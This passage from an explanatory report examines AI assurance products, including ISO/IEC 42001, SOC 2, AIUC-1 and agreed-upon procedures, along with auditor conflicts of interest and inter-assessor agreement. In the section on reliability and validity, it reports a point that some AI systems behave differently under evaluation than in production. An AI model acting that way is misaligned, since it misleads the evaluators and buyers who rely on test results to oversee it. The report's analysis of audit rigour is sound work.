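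The draft also requires a certification body to have insurance, or an equivalent, that covers injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to its clients' turnover. According to a note, "This is not product liability." The insurance covers damage from breaches of organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001, so an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected could not rely on it as cover for faults in the product.

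Accreditation bodies have started to apply these rules. IAF (2025), the international association of accreditation bodies, reports that its Canadian member accredited its first certification body for AI management against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 and now assesses all new applicants against the published text. BSI (2026) holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, British and Dutch bodies. But a firm without accreditation can issue what it calls an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the employer should look for the accreditation body's mark and confirm it with that body.

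### Why a certified vendor's model can still be unfair

Suppose the vendor's tests find that the software shortlists 60 per cent of qualified men and 45 per cent of qualified women. The vendor records the gap as a risk and assigns it to an engineer, and management accepts it for a year while the engineer looks for a fix. This can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard sets no maximum gap. The auditors should object if the vendor had set itself a limit of 10 percentage points and then ignored it. A rival with an identical product and a limit of 20 points would be within its limit and could hold the same certificate.

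For safety, too, the standard calls for a process to find and treat risks, but the organisation decides how much risk to accept. The general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 distinguish between a process and a product. Clients may not put the certification body's mark on a product or use it in any way that could suggest the product itself conforms.

There is still a good case for the certificate. A test of the ranking model may be out of date as soon as the vendor ships the next version, but a working release process covers that version too. Outside auditors examine real records and return every year. A vendor with no list of its models, nobody in charge of them and no records would struggle to pass, and seems especially likely to do harm without noticing. An accredited certificate could be strong evidence that the vendor manages its AI in an orderly way.

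ISO lets bodies that certify AI products use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of repeating the same checks, but they would still have to examine the product. Certification is voluntary and separate from the conformity assessments that some laws require.

### SOC 2 reports

Software buyers in the United States often ask for a SOC 2 report. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, publishes the criteria. The vendor describes its system and states that its controls meet the criteria, and an independent accountant examines both and gives an opinion on them. The criteria fall into five areas, which EY lists as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the vendor decides which of the others to add.

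A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, the vendor may have a procedure for removing access when employees leave. For a Type 1 report dated 31 March, the accountant would judge whether the procedure is suitable and in place. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the accountant would also check when a sample of the employees who left in those months lost access.

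The result of a SOC 2 examination is an accountant's opinion, not a pass or fail, and it can include reservations. A Type 2 report also lists the accountant's tests and their results. The opinion can be favourable even if some tests failed, because the accountant may judge that the controls met the criteria overall. The employer therefore has reason to read the failed tests as well as the opinion. The AICPA supplements its criteria with "points of focus", which are examples of what to consider. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company's controls needn't address every one, as long as they materially meet the criteria.

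These reports commonly list controls that the vendor assumes its customers will operate. For the CV software, the list would probably include human review of rejections, because the recruiters who do it work for the customers. The accountant would then not test that review, and the employer would have to supply the safeguard itself. Vendors may also leave their suppliers' controls out of the report. If the ranking software runs on another company's language model, the accountant may not have examined any of that company's controls.

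SOC 2 reports are restricted to the vendor, its customers and prospective customers, regulators and others who know enough to understand the system and its limits. Vendors often ask readers to sign a confidentiality agreement too. The employer could read the report before buying, but a rejected applicant could not.

SOC 2 has no separate area for AI. Baker Tilly recommends adding AI-specific risks to the existing criteria, which leaves much to the judgment of each vendor and accountant. This may change soon. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has proposed new criteria, with comments open until mid-January, and KPMG expects the revision to cover technologies such as AI. The AICPA is also revising the standards for how accountants perform such examinations. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) reports that the drafts contain stronger provisions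 on evidence and risk assessment, but none was final in late August.

### Agreed-upon procedures

An accountant can also issue a much narrower report, based on agreed-upon procedures. The client and the accountant agree on exact steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving an opinion. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* argues that SOC reports focus on IT controls and don't independently validate a model's accuracy or bias. Sensiba, an accounting firm, sells both kinds of report and offers the agreed-upon procedures report for this purpose.

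For example, the accountant could run 500 men's and 500 women's CVs through the software and report that it shortlisted 312 men and 241 women. The reader would then decide whether that difference is acceptable. Such a report addresses the employer's worry about fairness more directly than a SOC 2 report does. But it depends entirely on the chosen steps, and a vendor who expects trouble with older applicants could choose steps that don't involve age. The employer would learn more if it helped choose the steps.

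### AIUC-1 and its link to insurance

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as sending emails or changing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. According to Schellman, the first firm to audit against it, AIUC developed it with a law firm, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE. AIUC-1 has about 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

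Aguardic, a compliance-software vendor, counts seven data and privacy requirements in AIUC-1, all mandatory, including one to prevent data leaking from one customer to another. The nine security requirements, some of them optional, include having an outside team attack the agent. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists other requirements, such as logging the agent's actions and telling users when they are dealing with AI. A company must "implement or document" safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, so a written description could be enough. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a critique by Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to check what testing took place for safety and society, because documents alone can satisfy some of those requirements.

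AIUC runs the technical tests, and the auditor collects evidence and writes the report. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, covers an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC also accredits the auditors, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 relies on separate national accreditation bodies. Sensiba's accreditation is provisional until it completes an audit under observation.

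KPMG obtained the certificate in August 2026 for one product, an internal platform called aIQ Capture. The platform underwent more than 900 technical tests for problems including false statements, harmful content and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads). If a similar set had 100 tests for each of nine problems and the agent passed them all, its failure rate on each problem could still be as high as about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. That result would be useful, but only for attacks like those tested. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, made a broader claim, announcing that its certificate "validates" that its agents "operate safely".

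AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, the next test comes about six weeks later on average, compared with about six months if tests were annual. This is an advantage for products that change often, provided the tests can detect the change. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results.

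Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The company seeking certification decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. The CV vendor could submit a chatbot that answers applicants' questions and leave out the ranking software.

Certification makes a company eligible for AIUC's insurance. TBPN's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the first policy, issued to a company that makes AI voices, covers financial loss from hallucinations (false statements by the AI) and data leakage. Traditional insurers back the policy. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with an AIUC co-founder and a Schellman auditor, argues that insurance through Lloyd's of London gives the tester "skin in the game". Rune Kvist, another AIUC co-founder, compared the testing to crash tests in Fortune (2025): "It's not Toyota that does the car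 crash testing, it's independent bodies."

The incentive is real but limited to losses that the policy covers. If the software ranks a qualified applicant too low, that is neither a hallucination nor a data leak in the usual sense, so the insurer might lose nothing. Insurers also need losses to be predictable, not necessarily rare. If 1,000 companies each pay $6,000 and 20 of them each claim $200,000, the insurer collects $6 million, pays out $4 million and has $2 million left before other costs, even though 20 agents failed. AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests and issues the certificates, which creates further conflicts of interest.

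### The AICPA's joint offering

*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC announced an assurance certification in October 2026. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). According to the Journal of Accountancy, the certification is a pilot, with the full launch expected in early 2027.

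Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company's controls but doesn't require anyone to attack the agent, while AIUC-1 includes such attacks and repeats them quarterly. But the two differ in authority. An accountant issues the SOC 2 opinion under the profession's attestation standards, whereas AIUC-1's requirements and technical tests come from one young company. "Comprehensive" also seems too strong, because an employer buying from the CV vendor would still have to ask whether anybody compared shortlisting rates for men and women.

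### The products compared

The joint offering combines the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 rows of this table.

| Product | Subject matter | Criteria | Evidence | Period covered | Form of conclusion | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy's gap analysis | Whatever the client chooses | Often NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 | Client's answers and some documents | Time of the review | List of gaps, with advice | The client; others with the consultancy's consent |
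| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | Documents, interviews, sampled records | Three years, with yearly visits | Certificate | Anyone; the audit report normally stays with the client |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of controls | AICPA criteria | Documents and walk-throughs | One date | Accountant's opinion | Customers, prospective customers, regulators and other informed parties |
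| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation of controls | AICPA criteria | As for Type 1, plus tests of samples | Usually three to twelve months | Accountant's opinion, with tests and results | As for Type 1 |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The chosen agent and the controls around it | AIUC's requirements | Technical tests and an audit of controls | Annual audit, quarterly retests | Certificate and report | Anyone for the certificate; the vendor shares the report |
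| Agreed-upon procedures | Whatever the parties choose | The agreed steps | Results of those steps | As agreed | Findings without an opinion | The parties, and others if the report allows |

Some vendors hold several of these. Fieldguide, for example, has ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. An employer dealing with such a vendor should compare the scope statements. The CV vendor might have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its scheduling assistant, a SOC 2 report on its hosting platform and an AIUC-1 certificate for its chatbot. All three could be genuine without anyone having examined the ranking model.

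## Who pays the assessor and who checks the assessor

The CV vendor picked its three assessors, decided what each would examine, agreed their fees and will decide whether to hire them again. All three can still be third parties, because ISO/IEC's definition of independence doesn't depend on who pays. Kim and colleagues chose third-party assurance to prevent conflicts of interest. It does stop developers from assessing their own work, but an assessor who wants to keep a client still has a reason to please it.

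### How the client's money bends a result

A vendor can shop around. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an outside auditor passes 20 per cent of weak vendors and 95 per cent of sound ones. If a weak vendor can try three auditors and show the employer only a favourable report, its chance of getting one is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 per cent

provided the auditors judge independently of one another. Practically every sound vendor gets one too. A pass then raises the employer's estimate that the vendor is sound from 50 to 67 per cent, compared with 83 per cent when each vendor has only one try. None of the three auditors did anything wrong. Few vendors would pay for three full audits, but asking around about which firm is easygoing costs nothing.

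A narrow scope can have the same effect even with a strict auditor. If the vendor expects its ranking model to fail a bias test, it can order an audit of its release procedures instead. An auditor who suspects a problem with the model can then accept the job with that scope or lose it to a competitor.

A certification body normally charges for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit whether or not the client passes, but it still has a financial incentive to pass the client, because one that fails and gives up won't need surveillance visits in the following years.

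Credit ratings provide some evidence that who pays an assessor can affect its findings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the agency paid by the rated companies plausibly had more business at stake. AIQA Global calls itself the first independent firm to rate AI governance, and readers of its scores have the same reason to ask who paid for them.

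Finally, a firm may review its own work. A bad finding would then embarrass the firm as well as the vendor, which can distort the judgement of even honest people. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix client-paid auditing comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required yearly environmental audits of plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and files a report with the state's pollution board.

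Each of these audit teams needed degrees in specified subjects and a new certificate from the board every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. They inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

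The researchers worked with the pollution board to randomly assign about half of 473 plants around two cities to a different system for two years.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that auditors were told about | 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
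| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the second year, they also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings wrongly showed the plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

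The reform reduced false passes by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the reduction did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move an average plant to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and now had readings it could trust.

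Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as one package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that each would be weak alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, which would work against the re-checks. If auditors were assigned at random but paid too little, they couldn't afford to take the measurements. If they were paid more but not re-checked, plants could still bribe them. The last point fits a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

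The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The conflict of interest is much the same in AI, where the client also chooses and pays the auditor, and few people repeat an auditor's work. The lesson about re-checks probably applies best to technical tests, because a second team can run the same CVs through the same version of the software, and doing so may well be cheaper than sampling emissions from a chimney.

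The Gujarat approach carries over less well to judgements about governance. The law sets a numerical limit on sulphur dioxide, but no such number exists for adequate oversight, so there is no correct answer on which to base a bonus for accuracy. The pollution board could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, whereas most AI certificates are voluntary, so a vendor that dislikes its randomly assigned auditor could go without a certificate. Even if AI auditors became as truthful as those in Gujarat, vendors might not improve their products unless buyers or regulators acted on the reports.

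### Why a seal can be a bad sign

TRUSTe, an American company, certified the privacy practices of websites and let certified sites display its seal. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, used data on website safety to compare certified sites with uncertified ones and found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The difference remained among "complex" commercial sites, so it did not arise simply because shops have more opportunities to misbehave than hobby pages do.

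Edelman's explanation is adverse selection: a seal that is easy to get attracts the sites that most need to look respectable. The employer's calculations so far have assumed that every vendor undergoes assessment. If vendors choose whether to apply, the ratio that measures the value of a badge becomes

(share of sound vendors that apply × their pass rate) ÷ (share of weak vendors that apply × their pass rate)

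Suppose 20 per cent of sound vendors apply for a badge and 60 per cent of weak ones do. If the certifier passes 95 per cent of the sound applicants and 80 per cent of the weak ones, the ratio of a sound vendor's chance of holding the badge to a weak vendor's is 0.19 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.4. Seeing the badge should lower the employer's estimate that a vendor is sound from 50 to 28 per cent. If a stricter certifier still passes 95 per cent of sound applicants but only 20 per cent of weak ones, the ratio is about 1.6 and the estimate rises to 61 per cent.

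Certifiers have little reason to be strict if they are paid for each certificate and get nothing for rejecting an applicant, as Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. The earlier conference version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings. It said that, on average, 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result. Turning away 12 per cent of applicants may not make up for a poor set of applicants, and the changes may have improved privacy without affecting the other dangers in Edelman's data.

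Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* relays a complaint that TRUSTe did not handle cases involving software applications and that its website didn't explain this exception. A visitor who saw TRUSTe's seal next to a download button could easily have assumed that it covered the download. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it promised.

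Edelman's study shows a correlation and does not suggest that the seal made sites worse. It applies most directly to cheap, voluntary AI badges, especially those based on a vendor's own answers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate takes months of work, which should discourage some weak vendors. Selection also matters less if all large customers insist on a certificate, because sound vendors then have to apply too. An employer can therefore learn something by asking why a vendor got certified. A vendor that needed the certificate for a contract with a bank gives less reason for suspicion than one that volunteered for an unknown seal just after a scandal.

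### The accusations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up once valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar proof of compliance. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of fraud. The article, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleges that the company produced fake evidence, skipped major requirements and generated the auditors' conclusions. It also alleges that the company's "US-based auditors" were Indian firms that operated through American shell companies and approved reports without real checks.

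Delve denies this. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributed similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. In an April video, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper.

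Much less is established. Several clients, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to other platforms. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and that Y Combinator's chief executive said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. One of Delve's founders described this as "parting ways". An investor's loss of trust does not prove fraud, and The Tech mentions no finding by a court or regulator.

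The template defence may be partly right, because many small software companies have nearly identical controls and reports on them will share a lot of wording. But if the vendor's own compliance software wrote the auditor's conclusion, templates would not explain that, and the employer would have only the vendor's self-assessment, signed by the auditor.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be held liable for them. The CV vendor could buy a flawed report in good faith and pass it on to the employer. The employer can at least confirm that the accounting firm that signed a SOC 2 report holds a licence, and ask the firm which records it chose for testing. A licence doesn't show that anyone did the tests, but an auditor who chose the records should be able to answer quickly.

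### Can reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

Assessors who depend on clients' fees have a serious argument that they still have reason to be strict. Clients pay them for their credibility, which a firm would lose if it were caught passing bad clients. Large firms also have many clients, so losing one hardly matters to them, while a scandal could drive away the rest.

The strength of this reply depends on the chance of getting caught. For a purely self-interested firm, leniency pays if

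value of keeping the client > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose leniency would earn an auditor $50,000 in future fees from the CV vendor, and being exposed for it would cost the auditor $5 million. Leniency is then profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 1 per cent. If the chance were 20 per cent, a loss of just over $250,000 would be enough to deter the auditor.

In AI, the chance of a superficial audit being exposed could be very low, since rejected applicants can hardly trace a mistake to it. In Gujarat, auditors already risked losing their certificates, but the board did little to check their readings, so a reputation for leniency was worth more than one for accuracy. Large size doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about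 $27 million for other services to it. Andersen collapsed after Enron's accounting fraud came to light. Its collapse may well have made other firms more careful, but the risk of ruin had not made Andersen careful enough.

NTIA discusses holding auditors liable for false assurance, which could make it more costly for them if a bad audit is exposed. Removing the limits on liability in engagement letters would give auditors a strong reason to be more thorough. It would also raise their fees and insurance costs, and might lead them to write narrower conclusions or refuse to audit unfamiliar systems. Small specialist firms would find this hardest to survive, though some of them may understand AI better than the large accounting firms do.

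Reputation and liability are better checks on auditors if someone repeats part of the audit. In US financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms and can fine them.

### Other remedies and their costs

Separating advice from audit keeps assessors from reviewing their own work. ISO/IEC 42006 already requires this separation for bodies that certify AI management systems, and American law restricts the services that auditors may sell to the listed companies they audit. However, the client then has to pay two firms to understand the same system, and the auditor still has a reason to please a client that might rehire it. When Congress debated the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, three former heads of the US securities regulator spoke in favour of forcing companies to change audit firms regularly, but the Act did not require it.

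Accreditation bodies assess the assessors, and can reject incompetent firms and investigate complaints. But they generally charge the firms they accredit, so they have the same conflict of interest as assessors paid by the organisations they assess. Gujarat's system of certified auditors also shows that formal approval achieves little if nobody checks the auditors' work afterwards.

Professional standards apply to people as well as firms. An accountant who signs a false opinion can lose the right to practise. In ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice*, an accountant argues that the profession can build on its existing standards on ethics, independence and conflicts of interest. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* also objects to redefining independence for AI. BABL AI sells AI audits, and existing rules suit firms that already follow them. The argument still seems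 sound to me, because AI does not change why an auditor might want to please a client, but the rules would not give accountants the technical knowledge to test a ranking model.

Random assignment and central payment do the most to make auditors independent, but they also cost the most. The fee in Gujarat was almost 90 per cent above what plants usually paid, not counting the re-checks. A group of large employers could try something similar for CV software by collecting fees from vendors, assigning auditors from an approved list and repeating a fifth of the tests. Vendors would have to open their systems to firms they hadn't chosen, and some auditors on the list might know little about recruitment.

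Publication is cheaper, but publishing only the final report may achieve little. Gujarat's auditors already sent their reports to the pollution board, which considered them too unreliable to use. Requiring vendors to register each audit publicly before it begins, as medical researchers do with trials, would help more. In the example of three auditors, the employer would then know about the two audits that the vendor had not disclosed. Vendors might respond by ordering fewer audits.

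### The British plan

The UK government has set out the most detailed national plan for improving AI assessors. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), 524 companies worked in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, employing an estimated 12,500 people and contributing about £1.01 billion in gross value added, a measure of economic output. Firms that provide third-party assurance are a relatively small part of this market, so the figures are a poor measure of how much independent checking takes place.

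The department names four barriers. The first is quality, because the standards are still developing and buyers can't easily tell a good provider from a bad one. The department adds that "as much as 38%" of governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. This is the World Privacy Forum's figure again, which includes tools that only mention the criticised methods. The second barrier is skills, because an assessor may need to understand machine learning, law and governance, and no clear training route exists. The third is that assessors struggle to get information from clients who worry about revealing trade secrets. The fourth is a lack of money and forums for developing new methods.

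Payment by the client could worsen at least two of the four problems, though it is not one of them. A client that worries about an awkward finding has another reason to withhold information, and buyers find it harder to recognise quality if lenient firms issue the same favourable reports as strict ones.

The department considered three ways to improve quality:

- **Professional certification or registration of individuals.** This would help buyers find qualified people and give newcomers a career path, but it needs training courses that mostly don't exist yet. The department thinks it may be too early for a regulated professional body.
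- **Certification of assessment processes, such as a bias audit.** This could make services more consistent and help British firms sell abroad. It would also be slow and expensive. Comparable certification in cybersecurity takes six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against it because of the cost. Certifying a method too early could also suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.
- **Accreditation of assurance firms.** This would provide a recognised mark of competence, but there are few suitable standards. When the roadmap appeared, the national accreditation body, UKAS, was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

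The department chose to start with individuals. It promised a consortium to develop the profession and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026. The plan did not include certifying AI products.

BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names the Chartered Quality Institute and BCS, the professional body for IT, as founding members of the consortium. BCS had already called for registration of AI assurance professionals. In its first year, the consortium is to produce a framework of the skills assessors need. BCS's *AI assurance* also describes a voluntary code of ethics with standards for independence and accountability, and a professional register is under consideration. A code could require assessors to decline work on controls they had designed. Because the code is voluntary, assessors who want such work need not sign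 it unless buyers start to insist.

### Independence in the White House accord

In September 2026, the White House and leading AI companies announced an accord that calls on developers to have outside auditors or evaluators test whether their safeguards work. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

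Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm for a narrow review and receives a favourable report. If the firm helped design the controls, its objectivity is doubtful. If the review left out major risks, customers may mistake it for approval of the whole system. For Desai, the real test comes when an assessor finds a serious vulnerability and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the review's scope.

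Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, use transparent methods, disclose conflicts of interest and have their work independently reviewed. They would disclose their commercial relationships with the developer before starting, and state in each report what it leaves out. Desai also worries that assurance could become too expensive for small developers.

Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. The proposed remedies would benefit Schellman, because stricter qualification rules would probably exclude some of its competitors. The article also praises the joint offering of SOC 2 and AIUC-1, and Schellman audits against AIUC-1. The article's criticism of the accord is still right, because "independent" means little without a definition. But a developer could adopt all the proposed remedies and still choose its assessor, pay the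 fee and hire a different firm the next year.

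## Whether assessors and indices agree with one another

A developer that changes audit firms may get a different result, even if both firms are honest and the AI has not changed. Similarly, if the employer sent two assessors to the CV vendor and they disagreed, neither report alone would show how much of the result came from the vendor and how much from the assessor.

### Reliability and validity

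Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent assessments of the same thing give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its publisher says it measures. A reliable score can still be invalid. If an employer rated vendors by the number of pages in their AI policies, any two clerks would get the same figures, but the figures would be almost useless for judging how the vendors treat job applicants.

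An unreliable score, on the other hand, can't be very valid. Suppose two assessors try to measure the same quality, and each result is the true value plus a random error of the same typical size. If the errors are independent,

correlation of each assessor with the truth = √(correlation between the two assessors)

Two assessors whose scores correlate at 0.49 would each correlate with the truth at 0.70. This calculation fails if the assessors share a mistake, such as trusting the same forged log, in which case they will agree perfectly and both be wrong.

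Validity is harder to test, because there is no record of how well companies really govern their AI to check the scores against. Researchers could follow companies for several years to see whether the high scorers cause less harm, but many harms never come to light. IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance, also reports a point made by Elham Tabassi, a measurement specialist, that some AI systems behave differently under evaluation than in production. Two testers could then get identical results that are poor evidence of what the system does in use.

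### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two assessors independently judge whether the vendor meets the same 50 controls.

| | Second assessor: met | Second assessor: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: met | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| First assessor: unmet | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 37 | 13 | 50 |

They agree on 35 controls, or 70 per cent. But each marks about three-quarters of the controls as met, so they would often agree even if they ticked boxes at random at those rates. Both would say "met" 0.76 × 0.74 = 56.2 per cent of the time and "unmet" 0.24 × 0.26 = 6.2 per cent of the time, which makes about 62.5 per cent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

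κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.20

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In 1977 Landis and Koch proposed labels for ranges of kappa. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, but many researchers still use them. On their scale, 0.20 is on the border between "slight" and "fair".

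Between them, the two assessors failed 20 controls, but both failed only five of them. If the vendor fixed all 12 controls that the first assessor failed, eight that only the second assessor failed would remain.

Kappa has weaknesses too. With only 50 controls, its 95 per cent margin is about 0.34 either way. Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the assessors had agreed on 18 met and 17 unmet controls and split the other 15 as before, raw agreement would still be 70 per cent, but kappa would be 0.40. A fair report would therefore include the whole table. For maturity levels, a weighted version of kappa counts a disagreement between Levels 3 and 4 as less serious than one between Levels 1 and 4.

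The publisher of a governance tool could check this fairly cheaply by having two assessors review the same vendor's documents independently. Very few have published such a result. Studies that compare a company's self-assessment with an outside review of the same company are at least as rare. Some findings suggest that assessors may disagree. For example, experts told Kim and colleagues that they expected assessors' skills and judgements to differ, and auditors of hiring tools in New York City interpreted the same law differently. But nobody can yet estimate how well AI governance assessors agree in general.

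### The survey of audit readiness

Surveys have partly filled this gap, but people sometimes mistake them for comparisons with an outside check. In July 2026 Schellman (2026) announced that 74 per cent of enterprises say they are ready for an AI audit and that "only 27% actually are". Nobody tested the companies to get the second figure, which is the share of respondents who described their own governance programmes as fully mature. The text of Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026) and CIO Dive's report on the survey both make this clear.

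Researchscape, a survey firm, questioned 525 professionals in the United States between 13 April and 11 May 2026, all in selected roles at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in annual revenue. The results are unweighted. Both figures are therefore self-assessments, and they measure different things. A company can pass an audit without being fully mature, since minor nonconformities don't rule out an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so all 74 per cent could in principle be right.

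Other answers in the survey are better evidence of overconfidence. Only 57 per cent of respondents reported a formal AI governance policy. Even if everyone with a policy expected to pass, at least 17 per cent of the sample must have expected to pass without one. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI policy, so those companies would probably fail an audit against it, though they may have had an easier audit in mind. Only 44 per cent said they had AI-specific incident response procedures, so by the same reasoning at least 30 per cent expected to pass without them.

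Schellman sells AI audits and ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it gains if companies conclude they are less ready than they thought. This may explain the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

Surveys by other firms with something to sell gave very different figures. The accounting firm Grant Thornton found that 78 per cent of senior leaders were not confident they could show an independent assessor their AI governance readiness within 90 days, according to Shadow AI Watch. That leaves about 22 per cent who were confident, against Schellman's 74 per cent. *The State of AI Governance*, by the governance software seller Credo AI, puts the share of enterprises with mature enough governance at 4 per cent, based on a survey of 371 senior leaders. The surveys used different samples and questions, and leaders are likely to answer more optimistically when asked whether they could pass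 an audit than when the question specifies an assessor and a deadline.

IDC (2026), a market research firm, came a little closer to a real comparison by asking organisations to characterise their own approach to AI and also scoring them by its own method. Only about one in six of those that considered themselves "thrivers" reached the top stages, "managed" or "optimized". The scores cover AI strategy and data as well as governance, and they seem to rest on what the same respondents told IDC. If so, respondents gave their organisations a better overall label than their detailed answers support, but an assessor with access to the files might find a larger or smaller gap.

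### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Two indices compiled by outsiders provide more material for comparison because their compilers publish criteria and evidence. Since 2023 a team from Stanford and other universities has scored developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use afterwards. IBM got 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average was 41.

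Two members of the team independently scored all 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and gave the same score for 89.4 per cent of them, up from about 85 per cent in the two earlier editions. If both awarded about 31 per cent of the points, the average before companies replied, kappa would be roughly 0.75. This is good agreement, probably in large part because the questions are narrow. It is much easier to settle whether a company has disclosed the size of its training data than whether its oversight is adequate.

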